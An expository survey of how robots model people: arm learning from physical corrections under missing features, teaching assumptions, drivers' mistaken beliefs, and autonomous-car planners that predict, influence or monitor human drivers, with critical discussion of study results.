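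Losey and colleagues had ten people correct a real robot arm by hand, and compared an arm that learned from the corrections with one that used only impedance control. The arm began by tilting a cup in one task, carrying it too high in another and taking it over a laptop in the third. In all three tasks, participants spent less time and effort correcting the arm when it learned, and its paths came closer to the desired one. But the robot already had a feature for each of these mistakes. Its model is still fixed, with a passive update, because a push can change the weights but not the list of features.

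### A false lesson about the table

The person may care about something that isn't on the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes the arm away from their body because it is passing too close. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. The push also happens to bring the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

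Suppose the person's push moves the middle of the path 10 centimetres sideways and 6 centimetres down. Height is the only feature whose weight can change, and the total height falls by 0.18 metres, just as it did when the person pressed straight down. The penalty on height therefore rises by the same 0.36. The person meant only to move the path sideways, but that movement has no effect on the update because no feature measures it.

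After the person lets go, the arm moves lower for the rest of the task and may still pass too close to them.

### Comparing the push with the smallest one that would do

The push in the example is a strange way to lower a cup. Someone who only wanted it lower could have pressed straight down with much less effort. Bobu and colleagues use this to estimate how well the robot's features explain a push. They take the change in features that the push produced, then search for the smallest push that would have produced the same change. The estimate of β is:

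β = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people dislike effort. If the actual push is close to the smallest push that would have made the same change, the difference is small and β is high. If much less force would have been enough, β is low, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

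Suppose that 6 newtons of downward force lowers the middle of the path by 6 centimetres, that the person pushes in a plane (so k is 2), and that λ is 1. The push away from the body has 10 newtons of sideways force and 6 of downward force, so its squared size is 136. The smallest push that lowers the cup as much has a squared size of 36, which makes β 0.01. If the person had tried to press straight down with 6 newtons and drifted sideways by 1, the squared size would be 37 and β, the robot's confidence, would be 1, which is 100 times as high.

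Bobu and colleagues then need to turn β into a decision about how much to learn. They collect pushes for which they know whether the robot had the relevant feature, and record how β is distributed in each group. For a new push, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the robot's features explain it. The learning step becomes:

new θ = θ − α × *w* × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

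The factor *w* lies between 0 and 1 and depends mainly on that probability. At *w* = 1, the robot makes the ordinary update. At *w* = 0.05, the penalty on height in the example rises by 0.018 instead of 0.36, and at *w* = 0 the robot ignores the push. The drone's planner responded to a lower β by spreading its forecast, whereas this one responds by learning less from the push.

The arm's weights are continuous, so a joint update like the drone's is too slow during a push. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β first and then the weights. They estimate a separate β for each feature, partly because people often change several by accident. The other reason is that if a robot had as many independent features as there are directions to push in, no smaller push could match all of them at once. Under a single β, every push would then look efficient, including those meant to change something the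 robot has no feature for.

### Tests with 24 people

To collect the labelled pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup, with one push per run. They told each person whether to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle. The arm didn't learn during these runs. Afterwards, they computed what β would have been if the robot had used various subsets of the features, so they could analyse the same push with and without the relevant feature.

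β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Without it, the values were close to zero, but the pushes still changed the remaining features by a noticeable amount, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. The values for pushes that the robot could explain had a higher average and a much wider spread, because some people pushed more skilfully than others. A clumsy push can therefore look like one that the robot has no feature for, and the robot will learn too little from it.

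Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study with 12 participants aged 18 to 30, none of whom had used this robot before. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each participant worked with a robot that always made the full update and one that scaled the update by its confidence, without knowing how either worked.

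One measure was regret, the difference in features between the path the arm took and the path the participant was supposed to teach. Another was how far the weights moved in total during learning, since back-and-forth movement suggests that the person is correcting things the robot wrongly learned.

| Measure | Robot had the relevant feature | Robot lacked the relevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with inferred confidence (p = 0.001) |
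| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Shorter with inferred confidence (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot inferred its confidence (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) and whether it understood them (p = 0.46) didn't differ significantly. That makes sense if the method only prevents unintended learning. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle won't learn to hold the cup upright, however well it estimates its confidence.

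The results are good evidence that the method works in the conditions Bobu and colleagues calibrated it for. But the calibration data included pushes meant to change height and angle, the same two things participants corrected in the user study. A household robot would face requests nobody anticipated, and the study doesn't show whether the same calibration would hold for them.

### When the wrong feature fits

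Bobu and colleagues (2020) report the same correction study and add a test of demonstrations, in which the person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, height and distance from the laptop. The planner learned after the demonstrations, so it had time to compute a joint belief over 19 combinations of weights, with nine values of β for each.

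When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every combination of weights. But when Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were protecting the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, although protecting the laptop remained the best explanation it had.

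The opposite error occurred with height. The robot measured height by adding it up along the path, so the ideal demonstration would immediately lower the cup to just above the table and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural but scores worse. A single demonstration therefore produced low confidence even though the robot had the right feature, and the result became clear only when the demonstrations were combined. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, that the designers defined an existing feature in an unnatural way, or that people don't choose their actions as the Boltzmann model assumes. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act.

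### Finding what is missing

Even when detection works, the arm in the original example still passes too close to the person. The robot avoids learning something false about the table, but it cannot represent what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could ignore the push, stop and ask for clarification, or switch to a richer set of objectives and collect more data. They doubt that one correction could identify the missing feature, since too many candidates would fit. The person may care about the arm's distance from their body, its distance from their face or its speed near them.

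Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, develop the option of asking, for features that are already on the list. Their robot learns to carry a cup from several demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot between them, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own β:

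P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × featureᵢ(path))

If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations are about equally probable whatever the weight θᵢ is, so they contain almost no information about it. The robot looks for features that vary about as much as they would if people were ignoring them. For each such feature, it tells the person what it is unsure of, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to that feature and a low β to the others.

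In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned objective improved by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person its current behaviour. These changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test paths. Much of the gain came from the choice of β for each feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same choice in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the choice is only justified when the robot has told people what to attend to. The study was designed so that the robot always named the right feature, so it did not test whether the robot could identify that feature itself.

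The method would not solve the example of the person beside the table, because the robot can only ask about features on its list, and distance to people is not one of them. Merker and colleagues used a language model to choose relevant features from a list of eight. They note that researchers can also have language models generate features, or learn them from data. This could make missing features less common, but it could also lead to more accidental fits like the one with the laptop.

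### Literal and pedagogic people

The update rules so far assume that the person is only trying to get a better path. Someone who knows that the robot is learning might instead exaggerate, for example by pushing the cup almost onto the table to make the correction clear. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people literal if they act directly on their objective and pedagogic if they choose actions to teach it. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic.

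In one example, a robot watches a person walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal raises its probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was in fact literal, that certainty is unjustified, because they might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed.

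Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mismatches. Let U be the payoff that the person and robot share. Then:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The proof takes three steps. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is defined as the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching a literal robot is assumed to work at least as well as acting literally. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The theorem therefore requires that the person and robot have the same payoff, that the robot responds optimally to the person it assumes, and that the person's teaching, even if it isn't optimal, works at least as well as acting literally.

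A literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it is not always the better choice. For example, payoffs of 10, 5, 5 and 4 satisfy the ranking, but if half of all people teach, the pedagogic robot averages 7 and the literal robot 5.

Data from real people favoured the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants were told only to score well, and others were also told to teach a learner which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, a literal robot with pedagogic people inferred the safe colours more accurately than a pedagogic robot with literal people. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't significant.

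One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%.

Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that better prediction can make inference worse. A model can improve its overall score by predicting more accurately how often people take an action that already reveals their objective, while becoming less accurate about ambiguous actions, where the robot needs the most help. People in this work gave demonstrations in a grid rather than pushing an arm, but the results suggest that designers should be cautious about assuming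 that people's corrections are meant to teach.

### People who misjudge the robot

A person may also give sincere, careful feedback based on a mistaken belief about what the robot or its surroundings will do. If someone wrongly believes that the gripper is slippery, they may push the cup down towards the table so that it won't break if it falls. If they had known the grip was secure, they might have been happy with the higher path.

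Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. In a randomised trial in 2026, 211 people helped plan routes for a cartoon elf across a grid with holes in it. Everyone had the same goal of reaching a cookie without falling in. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn by watching whether the ground was slippery.

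Participants gave three kinds of feedback: they chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles to stop the elf and force a new plan. Shaheen and colleagues measured how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for stable or slippery ground. They also asked participants how likely the elf was to slip beside a hole, to estimate how much of the effect on feedback was due to that belief.

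The instructions changed people's beliefs about slipping, and those beliefs predicted their feedback. This indirect effect was 0.59 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) on maps that looked grassy and dry, and 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) on maps that looked icy. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing corrections with choices between routes probably wouldn't remove the problem. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the belief ratings didn't capture.

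The experiment used blunt statements about a simple grid, and most participants were university students, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a real arm. But inferred confidence would probably not reveal this kind of error. A person who fears that the cup will slip presses straight down, which is the most efficient way to lower it. β is therefore high, and the robot makes the full update, learning a lasting preference for low paths from the person's mistaken belief about its grip. To avoid this, the human model would need to include what the person believes about the robot as well as what they want, and the two are hard to tell apart from a single push.

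## An autonomous car merging in front of a human driver

An autonomous car has to move into the next lane, where a human driver is following another vehicle at the same speed. The car's planner requires a gap of 15 metres between those two vehicles, and the gap is 12. If the planner models the driver as a moving obstacle whose path doesn't depend on what the autonomous car does, it predicts that the gap will still be 12 metres in three seconds, so the car waits. In heavy traffic the next gap may be no larger, and the car may wait until its lane ends. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

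Many drivers would let the car in. If the driver slows at 1 m/s² for 3 seconds while the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the gap grows by ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 metres, to 16.5 metres, and the car can merge. But the driver would probably slow only after the car had started to move across, so a forecast that ignores the robot's plan would not include the slowing. The car's planner has to predict the driver's reaction before the car moves, whereas someone who pushes a robot arm is reacting to what the arm has already done.

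### Planning through the driver's reply

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, model the driver as maximising a reward function in response to the robot car's actions. The reward is a weighted sum of features, like the objective in the robot arm's planner. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists these features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the robot car. The researchers recorded one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes, then chose the weights that made this driving most probable under a Boltzmann-type model.

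The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

u_H*(u_R) = the driver's plan u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the robot's plan u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

x is the current position and speed of both cars, each plan is a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and R_H and R_R are the driver's and the robot's total rewards over the next few steps. The first line gives the driver's best response to one candidate plan. The second gives the plan that earns the robot the highest reward, given the driver's response to it. This is a leader-follower game with the robot as leader. The robot solves the problem again after each step.

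Searching through every candidate would take too long, so the planner improves one plan gradually by following the slope of the robot's reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the robot's plan, and the second is the effect that comes through the driver. To calculate the second, Sadigh uses the fact that the slope of the driver's own reward is zero at the best reply and has to stay zero as the robot's plan changes. This gives:

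∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the robot car can drift sideways by an amount *m*, from 0 in the middle of its lane to 1 at the line, and that the driver brakes at *h* m/s². Let the driver's reward be −*h*² − (2*m* − *h*)². The first part represents the driver's dislike of braking, and the second represents discomfort at being so close to the car without having slowed down for it. The best reply is *h* = *m*, and the formula gives the same slope of 1 because the second derivatives are −4 and 4. The driver therefore brakes at 1 m/s² when the car reaches the line, which adds 4.5 metres to the gap over 3 seconds. If the planner leaves out the influence term, as the second term is often called, drifting has no benefit and the car stays in the middle of its lane.

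Sadigh and colleagues gave the planner a goal in the next lane. The car merged behind the human driver when the planner treated the driver as a moving obstacle, but merged ahead when the planner used the response model, which predicted that the driver would brake. At an intersection, a car rewarded for letting the other driver go first backed up slightly. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without any hand-written rules for signalling.

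### Ten people in a simulator

Sadigh tested whether real people respond as predicted by having ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience, use a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator with a view from above. In one condition, the robot car's reward covered only ordinary driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the other, the reward also included a term for an effect on the human driver.

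| Extra term in the robot's reward | What the robot car did | Effect on the participants |
|---|---|---|
| The driver should go slowly | Merged in front | Lower squared speed, F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| The driver should move left, or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) than without the term |
| The driver should cross the intersection first | Backed up slightly | More participants crossed first, χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

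Participants moved in the predicted direction each time, although they didn't match a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. This is impressive for a model trained on one other person. But the conditions differed in the robot's reward, not its human model. The study therefore shows that the model was accurate enough for a car to influence people deliberately, but not whether it makes ordinary merging safer. Some of the effects also didn't require a subtle model to predict, since most people brake when a car pulls in front of them.

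*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) compares the response model with a moving-obstacle model and reports that the response model made the robot more efficient. Sadigh says that before such a planner could be used on a road, it would need more emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon, allowance for different kinds of driver, and a way to handle several drivers who react to each other as well as to the robot.

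This is still a fixed model, because nothing a driver does can change the reward weights or cast doubt on the best-reply rule.

### A driver who can't read the plan

The driver has to know the robot's plan to make a best reply to it. Sadigh argues that drivers extrapolate from what a car has been doing, and that over a short horizon this extrapolation will be close to what the car really does. The planner therefore assumes that the driver's prediction matches the robot's plan exactly.

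The assumption that the driver knows the car's plan becomes much stronger over several seconds. Suppose the car plans to cross the line in 3 seconds. A driver who knew this would start easing off now, and the gap would reach 16.5 metres by the time the car crossed. A real driver may notice nothing until the car begins to drift 1.5 seconds later. Easing off at 1 m/s² for the remaining 1.5 seconds adds only 1.1 metres, so the gap is 13.1 metres when the car crosses.

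Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) also object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that the model makes the driver a pure follower, who adapts entirely to the robot. A moving-obstacle planner does the reverse and makes the robot adapt entirely to the driver. Drivers often close a gap early so that nobody tries to enter it, and neither approach can represent this.

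Their alternative is a game in which both sides react at every step. It covers 5 seconds in ten steps. At each step, both players can observe where the cars are, and the driver responds to the robot's current action without knowing its later ones:

P(driver's action | state, robot's action) ∝ exp(Q_H(state, robot's action, driver's action))

The robot picks the action with the best average result over these responses. To find the values Q, the planner works out what both players would do in the last half-second from every possible arrangement of the cars, then uses the results to solve the half-second before it, and so on back to the present. The value of each action therefore includes the moves and countermoves that could follow. A driver in this game may accelerate now because a smaller gap will make merging a poor choice for the robot at the next step.

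The calculation is only practical with a crude description of the cars. Fisac and colleagues described the cars by their relative position and speed and their places across the road, using a grid of 226,800 states, and solved the game in advance. A second planner models the car's motion in detail but looks only half a second ahead. It adds the game's value for the final state to its own reward, so it favours manoeuvres that lead to good positions later.

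The experiment compared this two-level planner with the short-range planner alone, on a simulated two-lane highway where the robot car was rewarded for getting ahead of a slightly slower driver.

| Starting position of the robot car | Short-range planner alone | With the 5-second game |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, in the other lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Behind, in the other lane | Passed but didn't merge | Passed and merged in front |
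| Behind, in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Passed and merged in front |

To test whether planning further ahead explained the difference, Fisac and colleagues also gave the short-range planner a 2-second horizon and several starting guesses. It still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver held a steady 24 m/s, the robot car came up behind and had to brake hard, because at every step it predicted that the driver was about to accelerate out of its way. This is good evidence that the assumption about what the driver knows caused the failure.

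When Fisac and colleagues put the influence term back into the short-range planner, the robot car in the second scenario moved across before it had passed the human driver, and the two cars collided. The researchers therefore left the term out of their main tests. In the example of the drifting car, this term produced the extra 4.5 metres. If a real driver doesn't provide that space, the planner has moved the car towards a gap that isn't there.

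The game can still lead the car to drive inconsiderately. In one version, the car first drove up close behind the driver, because the game predicted that this would pressure the driver into changing lanes. Fisac and colleagues call this tailgating, and note that designers can penalise such behaviour in the robot's reward. They tested the car only with simulated drivers, who could predict its path for the next half-second. Each test included only one driver, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

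### A roundabout with a distracted driver

A response model predicts the human driver's reaction at each step, but a real driver may not react that way. A driver who is reading a message is not choosing the best response to a merging car, so the gap stays at 12 metres, and the car detects this when it is already partway across. This is the main objection to response models, and it is serious because the benefit and the danger both come from the car entering a space it would otherwise have left alone.

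*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety monitor that is separate from the planner. The planner can use any model of how the human driver responds. The monitor tracks the unsafe set, which contains every state from which a collision in the next 2 seconds can't be ruled out, even if the autonomous car takes the best available action to avoid one. If the cars reach the edge of this set, the monitor takes control and steers or brakes to avoid a collision.

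The size of the unsafe set depends on what the driver might do. Suppose the robot car has just merged and a driver is coming up behind it 5 m/s faster. The robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and the driver at up to 4. In 2 seconds, the gap could shrink by

5 × 2 + ½ × (4 − 2) × 2² = 14 metres

so with no room to steer, any gap under 14 metres is unsafe. If the monitor can assume that the driver won't accelerate, the gap shrinks by at most 5 × 2 − ½ × 2 × 2² = 6 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, the monitor would take over in the first case and leave the planner alone in the second. But if the driver then did accelerate at 4 m/s², the cars would collide after about 1.5 seconds whatever the robot did.

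Tian and colleagues use the driver's behaviour to adjust how much the robot assumes about the driver. Their human model has two hidden variables, the driver's role and β. A follower makes a noisy best reply to the robot's plan, while a leader chooses a path assuming that the robot will make way. β represents model confidence, as in the drone's planner, and can be 0.1, 1 or 20. After each observation, the monitor updates a joint belief over both variables.

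The monitor then predicts the driver's possible paths for the next 2 seconds and drops those with a probability below 0.001. It takes the strongest acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths as the driver's limits, and looks up the unsafe set precomputed for similar limits. When the driver behaves like either a follower or a leader, β is high, few paths remain and the set shrinks. When the driver fits neither role, β falls, all paths become about equally likely and the set returns to its full size.

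Including both roles matters because a driver who pushes ahead may still be predictable. If the model included only followers, this driver's behaviour would look like an error. With a leader in the hypothesis space, the monitor can predict that the driver will keep going and reduce the set accordingly.

The tests used three kinds of simulated driver at a roundabout and on a highway, with 20 encounters for each combination. The "modelled" driver played the leader-follower game well, the "noisy" one played it badly, and the "distracted" one held the same steering and acceleration whatever the robot did. The override rate is how often the monitor took over.

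| Setting and driver | Override rate, full set | Override rate, adjusted set | Robot's gain in reward from adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

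No collisions occurred in any of these conditions. The monitor intervened far less often when drivers cooperated. When they were distracted, it intervened almost as often as the full set required. Tian and colleagues were aiming for this pattern, but 20 encounters without a collision could still be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

They also removed each part of the model in turn at the roundabout. Without β, the monitor inferred the driver's role but treated the model as fully reliable. With a distracted driver, the robot collided in 25% of encounters, and the override rate was only 11.3, because the monitor had ruled out actions the driver then took. Without the game, the monitor kept β but assumed drivers ignore the robot. The robot had no collisions with the modelled driver, but the override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the full set. As with a pedestrian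 who sidesteps the drone, the driver's reactions to the robot kept confidence in the model low. The robot's reward was about 29% higher with the game included.

The two results together are a good reason to combine a response model with a test of that model. The response model makes the car less timid, and the test prevents it from relying on an unresponsive driver to react. But a driver who never changes speed or steering is fairly easy to recognise. A harder case would be someone who slows down, seems to give way and then accelerates, because the earlier observations would have raised the monitor's confidence in the model just before it needed to fall.

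Tian and colleagues then applied the monitor to 200 recorded encounters between pairs of drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the full and adjusted sets with a third set, calculated from what the other driver did over the next 2 seconds. The third set is the smallest their method could produce, but no monitor could use it on the road because it depends on the future. The adjusted set was much closer in size to the third set than the full set was, and the recorded drivers entered the adjusted set less often than the full set.

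Both cars replayed human driving, so the test shows how often the monitor would have interrupted normal driving, but not whether it would have prevented a crash. Real drivers entered even the smallest set fairly often. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how they turn predicted paths into limits, and to their assumption that the driver does the worst possible thing within those limits.

### Persuading a driver to give way

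In the roundabout study, the car inferred the driver's role. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025), that role can change in response to the car. The modelled driver watches the car, judges whether it is leading or following, and tends to take the opposite role. The car can therefore get a leading driver to follow by approaching an intersection as if it will go first.

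Followers in this model choose the plan with the best worst case, which usually means holding back. Leaders choose their best plan on the assumption that the other car will act as a follower. The planner divides its forecast into two stages. In the first, the driver keeps the current role. In the second, the driver reconsiders based on what the robot has done so far and switches roles with some probability. Each stage has two possible roles, so the planner considers four futures. It accepts a plan only if the probability of the cars coming too close is at most 2%.

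In the simulated test, two cars approach a crossing from different directions, each about 20 metres away and moving at about 4 m/s. Whichever car reaches the line first has priority. He et al. ran 1,000 random starts for each condition. If the robot used the ordinary leader-follower game and the driver began as a leader, the robot never went first. With the persuasive planner, it went first 87.8% of the time.

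The planner needs an estimate of how willing the driver is to switch. Overestimating it did surprisingly little harm:

| Driver's starting role | Real probability of switching | Probability the planner assumed | Robot went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.70 | 1.00 | 86.3% |
| Leader | 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
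| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 0.30 to 0.70 | 1.00 | about 96.5% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.98 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

No run broke the safety limit. A reluctant driver may have made so little difference partly because the driver can switch at every update. A driver with a 30% chance of switching at each update has an 83% chance of having switched after five.

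Underestimating willingness had a much larger effect. Persuasion worked when the planner assumed a probability of 0.98 and stopped entirely at 0.95. He and colleagues connect this change to the 2% limit. At 0.98, the chance that the driver refuses to switch is just within the limit, but at 0.95 it is 5%, so the planner rejects any plan that depends on persuasion. With a realistic level of doubt about a stranger, the planner would hardly ever try to persuade anyone. If its designers made it confident enough to try, its safety would depend on real drivers being about as accommodating as the simulated ones, who followed the same game the planner used to predict them. He and colleagues plan tests with people, which would also need to last long enough to show whether drivers stop giving way once they recognise what the car is doing.

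### A forecast for every candidate plan

The response models described so far need a reward function and a rule for how drivers respond. Many recent planners replace both with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) uses the term conditional behaviour prediction for a model that predicts the answer to "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

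*INTERACT* (2026) notes that most accurate traffic predictors forecast from past movements alone, not the robot's planned ones, and that predictors built specially for planning are often less accurate. It therefore adapts an existing predictor, SMART, without retraining it. SMART generates traffic one short step at a time, basing each step on where every vehicle was in the steps before. The planner adds the robot's intended positions to that history, so the other vehicles' predicted movements depend on what the robot plans to do.

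Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, use the same predictor, SMART. Their planner makes many random variations of the current plan and groups similar ones. For each group, SMART generates several possible reactions from the surrounding drivers and their probabilities. The planner uses these to estimate the chance of a collision, combines it with penalties for going slowly or leaving the intended path, and averages all the variations, giving much more weight to those with lower total penalties.

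The experiment compared the planner with four simpler ones that had the same predictor and optimiser, so the planners differed only in how they used the forecasts. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| How the planner used forecasts | Completed a lane merge | Collided at an on-ramp | Collided in a left turn | Deadlocked in a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the robot's plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
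| Conditional on the previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| One most likely reaction to each candidate | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions, with probabilities fixed over the forecast | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Several reactions, with probabilities that change along the forecast | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

At the on-ramp, all three simpler conditional planners collided more often than the one that ignored the robot's influence. Mustafa and colleagues explain that these three planners overestimated how readily the approaching driver would yield. For example, if a driver has a 60% chance of yielding, a planner that considers only the most likely reaction will treat yielding as certain. The full planner also considers the 40% chance that the driver won't yield, and it takes into account that the driver's first reactions will make later ones easier to predict. Other planners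 deliberately use this property to test a driver's intentions.

Mustafa and colleagues report only 20 runs per scenario, so the difference between 0% and 15% is three collisions. The merge rates look more like results from 16 runs, since 37.5% of 20 isn't a whole number. Still, the on-ramp results fit what Fisac and colleagues found with their influence term: a car that accounts for its effect on drivers can be more dangerous than one that doesn't, if it predicts that effect with too much confidence.

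Adrien (2026), in *Conduite autonome*, an article published in September on the French site Techno-Science, describes a simulated car that also considers several possible reactions from nearby drivers before it accelerates or changes lanes. In the underlying paper, *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to generate several plausible paths for the vehicle ahead, depending on the drivers' apparent intentions. Two programs use these paths as part of their input and learn by trial and error in a simulator, one choosing when to change lanes and the other how hard to accelerate. Physical limits, such as safe distances, guide the learning away from reckless manoeuvres.

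Adrien reports that the team used 2,325 recorded trajectories from German highways to train the prediction network, and gives these collision rates:

| Simulated traffic | New system | Systems used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 0.7% to 2.7% (four systems) |
| Emergency braking | 1.0% | About 24% (two systems) |
| 50% denser | 0.3% | 1.8% (two systems) |

The large emergency-braking result suggests that preparing for several futures helps most when a driver does something abrupt. But this system handles reactions differently from the one by Mustafa and colleagues. It generates the possible paths before choosing an action, so it doesn't seem to have a separate forecast for each action it considers. Anything it learns about the effects of its own driving comes from trial and error with simulated drivers, and may not carry over if real drivers react differently.

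### When drivers would have made room anyway

Forecasts learned from recordings can also mislead a planner about the effects of its actions. Suppose half of all drivers make room for merging cars and half don't, whatever the other car does. Merging drivers are good at telling the two groups apart from a slight change in speed or a wave, so they merge in front of 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. In 1,000 recorded encounters, they merge 500 times, and the other driver makes room in 450 of those merges.

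If the predictor can't detect the wave or the slight slowing, it will learn that drivers make room 90% of the time when a car merges and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Both figures are correct for the recordings. A planner that treats the difference as the effect of merging will calculate that moving across raises its chance of getting a gap by 80 percentage points. If it then merges in front of everyone, half of the drivers won't make room, because merging has no effect on the drivers in this example. The people in the recordings merged because they expected room, but the predictor learned only that merging and making room tend to occur together.

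*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that a forecast conditional on an action doesn't by itself establish how the world would respond if the robot chose that action. That conclusion needs explicit assumptions about causes. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) makes one such assumption when it compares how a driver would behave with and without the robot car and attributes the whole difference to the robot. It acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead. If so, the gap that opened while the robot was edging across may close when the queue moves.

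Testing a predictor on more recordings doesn't necessarily reveal the error, because each recording contains only what people chose to do. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example from a junction where one car can either turn ahead of another or let it pass. When the first car has to give way in the simulation, the model predicts that the second gets further and a third can set off sooner, while the predictions for the other cars hardly change. This is plausible, but in the recording the first car turned ahead of the second, so the recording can be used to check only the prediction for turning.

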